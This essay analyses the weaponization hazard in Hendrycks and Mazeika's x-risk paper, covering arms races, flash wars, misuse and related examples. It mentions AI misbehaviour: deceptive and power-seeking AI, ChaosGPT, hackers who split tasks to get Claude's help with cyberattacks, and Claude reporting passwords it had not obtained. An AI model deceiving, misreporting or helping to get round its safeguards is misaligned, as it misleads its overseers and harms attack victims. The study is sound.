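# Weaponization as a Hazard in "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" and the Intro to ML Safety Course

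## What is the 2022 paper, and where did its idea of weaponization come from?

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, is a guide to how artificial intelligence might cause an existential catastrophe and how research could make one less likely. Hendrycks was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mazeika at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They posted the paper in June 2022 and last revised it that September. Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that runs his public course, Intro to ML Safety ("ML" is machine learning). Weaponization, meaning the use of AI as a weapon or to make weapons, is the first of eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" listed in the paper.

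Much research on AI safety was motivated by existential risk, but "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" argues that the literature had no grounded discussion of risk and relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis". Its two authors proposed borrowing from hazard analysis and systems safety, which are used to prevent disasters in chemical plants and other dangerous operations. The main text covers the vocabulary of risk, how today's researchers can affect future systems, and the need to improve safety faster than general capabilities. The appendices add a longer account of the eight hazards, a set of research directions, and an "x-risk sheet", a fifteen-item questionnaire on which researchers explain how their work bears on existential risk.

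Hendrycks and Mazeika do not argue that catastrophe is likely. They note that people often think the probability is low, with some estimates in the single digits (in percent) over the next century. They are more definite about weaponization, which they describe on the first page as an existing risk that stronger AI will at least amplify. A few pages later, they also present it as a speculative route to existential catastrophe.

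### The risk equation

The paper defines a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to the hazard, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to its damaging effects. A failure mode is a particular way a system might fail. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction and a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

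"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" also defines a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. Someone who turns AI into a weapon seems to fit that definition better than the plain definition of a hazard, but Hendrycks and Mazeika list weaponization under hazards and failure modes.

They combine the terms in an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how prevalent the danger is. The equation is a checklist rather than a calculation, because its multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". In the paper's example, the owners of a chemical plant that might leak can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building the plant far from populated areas, or reduce vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

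A second version takes account of what happens after an accident:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

If people lose control of a strong AI (the paper's term for future systems powerful enough to raise existential risk), their ability to cope may be zero. Existential catastrophes are also permanent by definition. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk of such events is "limitlessly great". This is a fair way to express that nobody recovers from extinction, but it doesn't help in choosing between hazards. If every existential risk is infinite, weaponization and the other seven hazards are equally great risks. Weighting each by its probability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest for risks in general, doesn't change that. They also give no probabilities for the eight hazards.

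"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" uses "nines of reliability", a measure from the mathematician Terence Tao, to discuss how much safety is enough. If p is the probability of success, the number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Many systems are acceptably safe once they reach some number of nines, but no number is enough for existential risks, because a single failure is final. If we assume for simplicity that catastrophe strikes at random and at a constant rate (a Poisson process), each extra nine makes permanent failure ten times less likely and makes civilization last ten times longer on average.

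### Three scopes of risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika sort the risks from strong AI by how much of the world they involve. *AI system risks* concern whether an individual system can operate safely. *Operational risks* concern whether an organization can run a system safely. Examples include model theft, a poor safety culture, and operators who start ignoring alarms because there are too many. *Institutional and societal risks* concern whether global society, and the institutions with a decisive influence on AI, behave in an efficient, informed and prudent way.

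Weapons belong to this last and widest scope, where the paper's examples are an AI arms race and the incentives to create AI weapons or to use AI to create weapons. Making a model more reliable therefore does not by itself reduce the risk, because a reliable model can be a reliable weapon. The boundaries between scopes are loose, however. If a terrorist group steals a model from a laboratory, the theft is an operational failure with societal consequences.

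"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" also rejects the older habit of tracing an accident to one "root cause". It treats safety as a property of a whole system of people, machines and rules, in which competition, bad incentives and poor leadership contribute to failures without directly causing them. On that view, arms races are a proper subject for AI researchers even if no code has failed.

### The eight hazards and their changing names

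The list, in the paper's order, runs:

1. **Weaponization:** states or malicious actors put AI to destructive use, which could be an "on-ramp" to other, worse risks.
2. **Enfeeblement:** people delegate so many important functions to machines that know-how erodes and humanity can no longer govern itself.
3. **Eroded epistemics:** misinformation and highly persuasive AI leave people less rational and less able to decide things together.
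4. **Proxy misspecification:** an AI pursues a faulty, measurable stand-in for what people value, and pursues it to an extreme.
5. **Value lock-in:** technology entrenches the values of one powerful group, or society gets stuck in a bad equilibrium.
6. **Emergent functionality:** systems develop capabilities or goals that their designers did not anticipate.
7. **Deception:** systems mislead people because doing so helps them to reach their goals.
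8. **Power-seeking behavior:** systems acquire power because it is useful for almost any goal, and so become harder to control.

A weaponized AI can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its owner asks, unlike a deceptive AI, which is dangerous because it departs from what its makers wanted.

Readers who have seen the list elsewhere may remember different names. The final version of the paper uses "proxy misspecification" and "emergent functionality" in both the main text and the longer appendix. It also mentions "proxy gaming" in passing, in a discussion of anomaly detection (software that flags unusual events). The ML Safety Course syllabus uses "proxy gaming" in place of "proxy misspecification", in a lecture called "Possible Existential Hazards". Weaponization comes first in both lists, but the syllabus has "persuasive AI" where the paper has "eroded epistemics".

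CAIS later produced a version for the general public. A repost of it, DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk*, opens with weaponization, misinformation, proxy gaming, enfeeblement and value lock-in. So eroded epistemics had become misinformation and moved up to second place.

This public version probably reached many more people than the paper did. In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, supported by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Reporters went to the CAIS website to find out how AI might cause extinction. Gizmodo described "eight broad risk categories". The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* listed weaponized AI first in its summary, with the example of drug-discovery tools that could be used to build chemical weapons.

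A later overview by the Center for AI Safety replaces the 2022 paper's eight categories with four: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Weaponization no longer has its own heading. Engineered pandemics and chemical weapons now come under malicious use, while autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and automated retaliation come under a military arms race. This roughly separates rogue actors from competing states, which the 2022 paper covered in a single entry. "Proxy gaming" is still included, under rogue AIs.

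### Weapons and misuse in the 2021 paper

Much of the 2022 paper's framework comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda for machine learning by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues. The agenda has four parts: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering ML systems) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the setting around a system, such as weak computer security or poor decisions by leaders). In the December 2021 version, Hendrycks and colleagues still called the fourth part "External Safety".

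A footnote gives an early form of the risk equation, using a wet floor as the example instead of the chemical plant. A fan dries the floor, a warning sign keeps people off it, and a fall harms young adults less than the elderly. The scopes of risk also appear there. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted them from a US Department of Defense framework, replacing personnel management risks with risks from ML systems.

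No hazard in the 2021 paper has the name weaponization. The ingredients are there, but they are scattered.

The fullest passage is in the section on anomaly detection. People who want to misuse an ML system have a reason to try something new, because familiar misuse is much easier to spot. Hendrycks and colleagues write that such people may eventually "repurpose" ML systems for social manipulation, research on novel weapons, or cyberattacks. A detector could flag the odd behavior for human review and switch the system to a safe fallback, though the attackers may use ML themselves to avoid detection.

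For malicious use in general, the passage cites "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), a report by Miles Brundage and 25 others. One of them was Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Brundage and his co-authors sorted the dangers into threats to digital, physical and political security. They were concerned with crime, terrorism and repression rather than human extinction.

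For novel weapons, the 2021 paper cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might contain a black ball, "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". If AI speeds up research on weapons, it also speeds up the drawing, though the 2021 paper only cites Bostrom's article and does not spell this out. In the 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the definition and want anomaly detectors to help find black balls.

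Another section of the 2021 paper covers hazardous capabilities that emerge without anyone noticing. As the language model GPT-3 grew, it became able to do arithmetic, though nobody had explicitly trained it to. Users of an image-generating model discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures. These examples are harmless, but Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine careful prompts that draw out bomb-making instructions. A developer could then unknowingly release a model useful to a weapon-maker. The researchers suggest that large research groups scan their models for such abilities.

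The paper has a separate section on computer security. Hacking takes specialized skill, but a model fine-tuned for it could sharply reduce the skill needed. Attacks on targets such as power grids might also become faster, stealthier and more numerous. The paper calls this a "looming threat to international security" but also says its severity is speculative.

The word "weaponized" does not appear until the section on decision-making by political leaders. According to that section, nuclear weapons were a dependable technology but became especially unsafe during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turbulence. Future crises may be just as risky "as ML continues to be weaponized". Two references support the phrase: a 2021 article by Stuart Russell and three others, "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned", and a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons with more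 than 30,000 signatures. The section treats weaponization as already under way, and as background to its proposal for better forecasts and advice for leaders.

Last, an appendix lists five abstract hazards. One is "Adversaries & Deception", which covers dangers from a person, system or force that aims to attack, subvert or deceive. This is the closest thing to a formal category for weaponization, but it is much broader, since it includes people who attack ML systems as well as people who use them to attack others.

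The 2022 category seems to have grown out of these passages, though this is an inference from how close the texts are. Hendrycks is an author of both papers. The verb "repurpose" appears again in the 2022 paper's short description of weaponization, and the longer entry cites two reports on automated cyberattacks that are also in the 2021 bibliography. The entry does not cite Brundage or Bostrom, who are both cited again under anomaly detection.

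### Why the 2021 paper said so little about existential risk

In the fifth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of online essays that he co-wrote, Hendrycks explained that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post covers many of the same research areas, adds a few, and explains how each bears on existential risk. An appendix to the 2022 paper does the same, in places word for word.

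In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues already defined their field with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". They gave their highest importance rating to problems where progress would reduce the risk of "more plausible permanent catastrophes", a phrase close to the later definition of an x-risk.

So the change between the two papers seems to be more a change in what Hendrycks was willing to say to machine learning researchers than a change of mind. That is his own account, however. His three co-authors on the 2021 paper did not help write the 2022 one, so we can't assume that they all privately held its view of weaponization.

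The new framing connected cyberattacks to existential risk. In 2021, the dangers described were destroyed information, damaged infrastructure and a threat to international security. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika added that large automated attacks could provoke conflict between great powers, which gives countries a reason to seek devastating new weapons, including AI weapons. They count such weapons as existential risks.

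## What does the paper mean by weaponization, and how could it lead to existential catastrophe?

Hendrycks and Mazeika never define weaponization, so readers have to infer its meaning from several scattered passages.

"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" describes weaponization most narrowly in its main text, where malicious actors "repurpose" AI to be highly destructive. That description alone would leave out armies, which needn't be malicious, and systems built as weapons from the start. The entry in Appendix A is much broader. Its first paragraph is mostly about states and their armed forces, and rogue actors appear only in the second. The discussion of societal risks also distinguishes "creating AI weapons" from "using AI to create weapons". A drone that picks its own targets is an AI weapon, whereas a program that designs a nerve agent is a tool for creating weapons, and taking the program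 away no longer helps once its user has the recipe.

Taken together, these passages describe weaponization as the deliberate use of AI by a state or a malicious actor to cause large-scale harm or be able to threaten it. The AI is the weapon, part of the weapon, or a means of making one. Only getting the weapon has to be deliberate, because the entry also covers a war that starts by accident.

The questionnaire in Appendix C lists "weaponized AI" and "maliciously steered AI" separately among its examples of hazards that research might address, without explanation. The second may mean an ordinary system that an attacker has taken over, since Hendrycks and Mazeika warn elsewhere that hackers could direct insecure AI systems maliciously. But the main text counts systems repurposed for destruction as weaponized, so a system taken over for that purpose would fit both categories. The list is long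 and informal, and it's probably a mistake to infer much from it.

Other writers count different things as weaponization. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on policies to control weaponization, lists three kinds of dangerous capability: the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous or semi-autonomous military functions. It includes mass-produced propaganda and deepfakes in the military category, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika would classify them as eroded epistemics.

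Their entry contains three different routes to disaster, each of which takes up only a sentence or a few.

### Route 1: states arm because their rivals might

The country with the most intelligent AI could gain a strategic advantage, so Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that countries may find it hard not to build increasingly powerful weaponized AI. They leave out the connecting step, which is that no country can be sure its rivals will hold back, so each arms even if all would prefer that nobody did.

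A year later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. A military leader might choose to give weapons more autonomy if they believed that doing so carried a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons, but that holding back carried a 99% chance of losing a war.

Whether arming makes sense depends on how bad the leader considers extinction (E) and defeat (D). If losing control means extinction, the expected harm is 0.10 × E from arming and 0.99 × D from holding back. (This ignores the chance of arming and losing anyway.) The leader therefore arms whenever extinction seems less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. Someone who regards defeat as the end of the nation could easily think so. For people in countries that are not at war, extinction is far worse relative to that defeat, but they have no say in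 the decision.

However, the example conflates losing control with human extinction, giving both a 10% chance. If only one loss of control in ten ended in extinction, the leader would be taking a 1% risk of extinction, which would make arming more tempting and less deadly than the example suggests.

There are reasons to think that this arms race would make war more likely, though not inevitable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leaders who can send machines instead of soldiers don't have to worry about soldiers dying, which removes one of the main political barriers to starting a war. Fast-changing technology also makes it hard to tell who is stronger, so a state may wrongly believe that it would win. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) adds that AI could undermine "second-strike" forces, which let a country hit back after a nuclear attack. A country that expects to lose that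 ability has a reason to strike early.

The Cold War is mixed evidence here. Competition produced arsenals that neither side wanted, but no nuclear war followed. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute that more to luck than to wisdom. They may be right, but a single case isn't enough to tell.

### Route 2: a false alarm becomes a war

The second route is an accident in an automated retaliation system. It would go roughly like this:

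1. Attacks become so fast that people cannot respond in time, so armed forces let machines retaliate on their own.
2. One country's system detects an attack that never happened, and strikes back.
3. The other country's system detects this strike, which is real, and retaliates.
4. The exchange grows before anyone has worked out how it began.

Only the second step involves a malfunction. The machine in the third step does what its designers intended, so a country can't protect itself just by making its own system more accurate.

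Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes. The market soon recovered, but a bombed city would not. They also describe a September 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on.

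Together these cases show that false alarms happen and that automated systems can escalate faster than people can react. They don't show that a nuclear power would take humans out of the loop, which this route to catastrophe depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues think competition will push armed forces to do so, since the side that waits for a human decision is slower. They also describe a variant in which AI helps cyberattackers hide, so the victim might retaliate against an uninvolved country and widen the war.

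### Route 3: one attacker is enough

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that rogue actors could still do great harm even if researchers solved alignment and all the superpowers agreed not to build destructive AI. As with nuclear and biological weapons, a single irrational or malevolent actor is enough to cause it. Unlike with those weapons, a thief might be able to copy and paste a powerful AI system.

"Solved" here has to mean that an AI does what its operator wants. If it meant that the AI reliably refuses to help with mass murder, the thief would first have to remove the refusal, and the argument would depend on how hard that is.

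Some arithmetic shows why the number of actors matters so much. If each of n actors independently has a probability p of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, the results are:

| Actors able to attack | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows the true value of p. Adding years raises the probability just as adding actors does, so ten actors over a hundred years also give 63%.

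Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about engineered pandemics. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and say that the risk is proportional to the number of such people. That is nearly true while the risk is small, as the first two rows of the table show, but not when it is large, because a probability can't exceed 100%. To keep the chance of an attack at 1% a year with 30,000 capable people, each person's chance of attacking in a given year would have to be about one in three million. If AI made a hundred times as many people capable, each person's chance would have to be about one in 300 million.

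Independence means that one actor's decision to attack doesn't change the probability that another will. This assumption is unlikely to hold, because attackers imitate one another, and a war or an ideology can prompt many of them to act at once. For the same p, such clustering makes both years with no attacks and years with many attacks more likely. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 actors attack together or not at all, the chance of any attack falls from 63% to 0.1%, but an attack would involve all 1,000.

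The formula also counts failed attacks, which may be most of them. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, the chance of a successful attack in a given year is about 1% with 1,000 actors. So a good defense can matter as much as limiting the number of actors.

### From mass harm to permanent loss

All three routes end in a war or a mass killing. Showing that either would be an existential catastrophe takes a further argument, because an existential catastrophe has to be permanent.

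Hendrycks and colleagues say that the Black Death killed 200 million people, which they scale up to the equivalent of four billion today. Humanity's recovery shows how wide the gap is between mass death and existential catastrophe, but it doesn't prove that we would recover again, because an engineered disease could be worse than any natural one. Their fictional scenarios also fall short of existential catastrophe. The bioterrorism scenario ends with millions dead, and the automated warfare scenario ends with devastation on both sides.

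Surveys of experts have the same problem. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over several anonymous rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that AI-related weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions, and 12% with practical, cost-effective ones. But "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a single very expensive cyberattack would count. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, and even that threshold is only about a tenth of humanity, far short of extinction.

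The argument relies on the on-ramp claim to bridge this gap, but Hendrycks and Mazeika assert that claim more than they argue for it. They also state it with varying strength. In the main text, they write that weaponization could be an on-ramp to "other x-risks", and the word "other" implies that it is already one itself. They are more cautious in Appendix A, where they write that "some are concerned" that it may lead to "more dangerous outcomes". In the Appendix B passage on cyberattacks, great-power conflict and the search for new weapons, they call weaponized AI an x-risk outright.

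The causal order also differs, with weapons leading to war in Appendix A and war leading to weapons in Appendix B. Both can be true, and in an arms race each could cause the other. But even if that cycle became increasingly violent, it would be an existential catastrophe only if the damage became permanent.

The 2023 overview suggests two such points. One is loss of control. If armies have already given AI systems weapons and the authority to use them, an AI that stops obeying will be far more lethal than one without weapons. The other is permanent tyranny. Dictators have always needed the cooperation of many people, and their regimes have often fallen when they died. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance could let a small group rule without that cooperation, and a regime run partly by AI, which does not age, might not fall when its leader dies.

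These cases are more convincing than a direct jump from attack to extinction, but the permanent damage in each comes from another of the eight hazards, power-seeking behavior in the first and value lock-in in the second.

80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* likewise argues that cyberwarfare is unlikely to be an existential threat on its own and would most likely become one indirectly, such as by leading to the launch of nuclear weapons or the theft of information needed for a bioweapon. Engineered pandemics are the best candidate for a weapon that could itself cause an existential catastrophe, but the 2022 entry mentions biological weapons only as a comparison.

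Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the idea of single root causes, so they could reply that weaponization matters if it makes several kinds of existential catastrophe more likely, even if it never causes one by itself. That position is reasonable, but it supports calling weaponization a risk factor, which is a weaker claim than the one in Appendix B.

### How it differs from power-seeking and deception

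Weaponization needs a person who wants a weapon. Power-seeking and deception don't need anyone to want anything bad.

A laboratory therefore could not prevent weaponization by making its AI obedient, whereas making the AI honest would deal with deception in that AI, whoever used it.

Weaponization and power-seeking still overlap. The paper's entry on power-seeking ends with political leaders who want the most powerful AI for strategic advantage, which is also the motive in Route 1. People can also create a power-seeking AI on purpose. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned it into an agent instructed to "destroy humanity". According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it looked up nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but it could not plan well enough to do more. A more capable successor would be an example of both weaponization and power-seeking.

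### Is it really one category?

An obvious objection is that the entry lumps together misuse, arms races and accidents. A treaty between great powers might slow an arms race but do nothing about a terrorist with a stolen model, while tight restrictions on access might stop the terrorist without affecting armies. It's also unclear what a single probability for "weaponization" would measure.

The 2023 overview largely answers this by separating malicious use from the AI race. It sorts risks by cause, which is somebody's intention in Route 3 and competition in Routes 1 and 2. An accidental war belongs under the AI race, rather than with accidents, because competition is why the retaliation was automatic. Governments that use AI to oppress their own people come under malicious use, alongside terrorists.

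In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify risks differently, using a decision tree based on who created an AI and what its creators intended. If the creators meant to do harm, the result is classed as "state weaponization" if they were acting for a government and "criminal weaponization" if they were not. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. To guard against criminals, Critch and Russell suggest scrambling a program's code so that nobody can strip out its safety checks, though the methods with good theoretical foundations were still too inefficient to be practical. For states with strong AI laboratories of their own, they suggest only AI that helps countries negotiate, which they admit is a long shot.

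The tree does not clearly classify repurposed technology, however. If a terrorist uses a medical program to make poisons, the program's creators intended no harm, so the case should fall outside weaponization. Yet one of Critch and Russell's examples of criminal weaponization is someone adapting delivery-drone software so that the drones carry explosives.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues takes its 24 categories from *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from earlier frameworks. It has separate categories for weapons and cyberattacks, for competition between developers or states, and for "dangerous capabilities", which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in two of the three.

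Keeping weaponization as a single category also makes some sense, because one route to catastrophe can lead to another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a race between companies could lead one of them to save money on security, after which its AI leaks to someone with bad intentions. An AI that a government built for its army during an arms race could leak to a terrorist in the same way.

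## Do the paper's examples hold up, and what has happened since?

All three routes to catastrophe depend on the assumption that AI can be a useful weapon, or at least useful to people who want one. Hendrycks and Mazeika support that assumption with five examples in one sentence of Appendix A. The examples on air combat and chemical weapons rest on experiments done on computers. Those on cyberattacks and nuclear command rest on policy reports about what attackers and armed forces might do. The last, that superpowers have refused to ban autonomous weapons, has no citation. Even if all five were solid, they would only show that AI is becoming useful to armies and attackers, leaving open whether that could end in permanent catastrophe.

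### Aerial combat

The first example is that deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, can "outperform humans at aerial combat". The evidence is a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams spent less than a year training AI agents to fly a simulated F-16 in close-range dogfights. In August 2020 the winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot with the call sign "Banger" in all five of their fights.

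If the two had been evenly matched, the agent would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. So the result is fairly good evidence that the agent was better than this pilot in this simulator, but weak evidence about how it would do against other pilots. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, an article from the laboratory that built the simulator, concludes that AI agents could surpass "human experts", but only one human took part in that final match.

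Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* describes how artificial the fights were:

- The agent had perfect information about both aircraft, whereas a real pilot has to rely on sensors and eyesight.
- Neither side had a gun to fire. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside an imaginary cone, one degree wide and 3,000 feet long.
- Training rules normally forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take certain nearly head-on shots. The simulation had no such limits, but Banger still had the habits that those rules instill, and said that the AI could exploit them.

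The cone is only about 50 feet across at its far end, so the fights rewarded very precise flying, the agent's great strength. Heron had trained it on at least four billion examples. But some conditions helped the human. Banger sat in a chair, never feeling the crushing forces of a tight turn, and could change tactics between fights, while the rules barred the agent from learning during the event.

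DARPA's program manager said the AI had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment". "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" is also more careful in its main text than in its appendix, claiming only that deep reinforcement learning has pushed "the boundaries of aerial combat".

Since then, the US Air Force has tested the technology in real aircraft. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes the first dogfights, in 2023, between an AI-flown jet and human pilots. The AI's jet, the experimental X-62A, came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. Kohler doesn't report who won, so the flights are evidence that an AI can dogfight safely near people, but not that it fights better than they do. According to FLYING's *AI-Powered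 Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*, Chinese military researchers have reported that an AI beat a human pilot, but both aircraft were small drones, and the human flew one from the ground.

Tests in 2026 dropped more of the simulator's simplifications. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the X-62A carried out 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor instead of perfect information. DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, modified so the pilot in the cockpit can hand over control with a switch. Stassis's *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) reports that in November uncrewed jets flew in formation under AI control and practiced fighting opponents beyond visual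 range, both for the first time.

One of these uncrewed jets has also fired a live missile at a virtual target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that such aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator will always decide whether to release one. In the same announcement, a general praises the aircraft's ability to carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person approves the shot and the machine does the rest. But a pilot could set the parameters as narrowly as one particular aircraft or as broadly as anything hostile in a large area for the next hour, and the broad setting would leave little for the human to decide.

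The example was therefore overstated in 2022 but is much stronger now. However, these were all tests. DARPA's program manager said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI would perform well and deserve trust in a real war.

### Chemical weapons

The second example, "AlphaFold has discovered new chemical weapons", is wrong about both the program and the discovery. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The cited source is a 2022 commentary by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, who describe an experiment with a different program. The final version of "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" still has the mistake in its appendix, though its main text correctly refers to "ML-based drug discovery" instead.

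Ekins runs a drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. A Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to explain how people could misuse its technology. As Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the possibility had never occurred to the team. They set their molecule-designing software, which normally steers away from harmful substances, to look for them instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 designs that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

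The known agents are the most persuasive part of the result because they show that the search could find real weapons. They are only a partial check, since the team had deliberately steered the program toward that kind of molecule. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, points out that nobody made or tested any of the new designs. Saying that the program "discovered new chemical weapons" is therefore too strong. According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool, whether or not the particular molecules are as toxic as predicted.

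The correct version arguably supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument better than the mistaken one. AlphaFold came from one of the world's richest AI laboratories, whereas Ekins's company is far smaller and its program resembled open-source software that was already easy to get. If a small team can do this in an afternoon, a rogue actor would not need to steal anything from a leading laboratory.

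It might not help such a person much, though. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, call the experiment a "wake-up call" but give two reasons for calm. Invernizzi, a co-author, also worked on the original commentary. The first reason is that international law would still count any new agent as a chemical weapon, and so ban it, which matters to governments but hardly to terrorists. The second, better reason is that chemists already know how to make the traditional agents, so an attacker would find it easier to use one of those than to develop a new one. Brackmann and colleagues also recall early fears that 3D printing would give people the equipment to make such weapons, fears that had not come true as expected.

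A list of molecules is also a long way from a weapon, since somebody still has to make the substance and use it. General-purpose chatbots worry people more because they might help with several stages of the work. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2026 paper, notes that the best language models can solve graduate-level science problems and can automate harder tasks when they work as agents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety policy of xAI, Elon Musk's company, in which xAI concedes that advanced models without safeguards could "lower the barrier to entry for bad actors" seeking chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. This is close to Route 3, in which the danger grows with the number of people capable of an attack. But this is a forecast of what could happen without safeguards, and none of these sources describes an attack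 with a chemical weapon that an AI designed.

Ekins says that the commentary's editor and reviewers removed details even after the team had censored itself. Its publication led to invitations to advise governments, a phone call from the FBI, and proposals for collaborations and business ideas. Ekins now asks whether publication "should have even happened". The people who needed the warning received it, but everyone else could also learn from the commentary that such misuse was possible.

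### Automated cyberattacks

Hendrycks and Mazeika next write that researchers "have been developing AI systems for automated cyberattacks". They cite two policy studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Automating Cyber Attacks*, by Ben Buchanan, John Bansemer and three others, considers which stages of an attack machine learning might improve, and treats the technology as overhyped but too important to ignore. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, by Dakota Cary and Daniel Cebul, looks at attacks on industrial control systems, such as those that run power plants. Both are mostly about what attackers could do, so they were weak evidence that anyone had built a dangerous system. The 2022 paper would have been more accurate if it had described such systems as a prospect.

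Hackers have since used AI to carry out cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its AI, Claude, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. That November it described a more automated campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers gave Claude about 30 targets, and it did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. They got Claude to help by breaking the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing defenses. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

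This is what the paper's main text means by malicious actors who "repurpose" AI, since Claude is a general assistant that nobody built as a weapon. But the harm in these cases was theft and espionage, which is far less serious than what worried Hendrycks and Mazeika: attacks large enough to start a conflict between great powers.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models sound formidable, so an outside assessment is useful. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear whether the model was also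 much better at finding flaws in practice. An attacker needs to do both, but many known flaws remain unfixed, so better exploitation is dangerous even by itself.

The restriction on models of this class soon ended. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### Nuclear command

According to the fourth example, military leaders "have discussed having AI systems have decisive control over nuclear silos". The source is Michael Klare's *Skynet Revisited* (2020), an article for the Arms Control Association that warns against automation in the systems governments use to control their nuclear weapons. The best-known proposal of the time came from American defense scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. In 2019 they argued that new missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an AI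 system with responses chosen in advance. General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI center, publicly opposed using AI in nuclear command.

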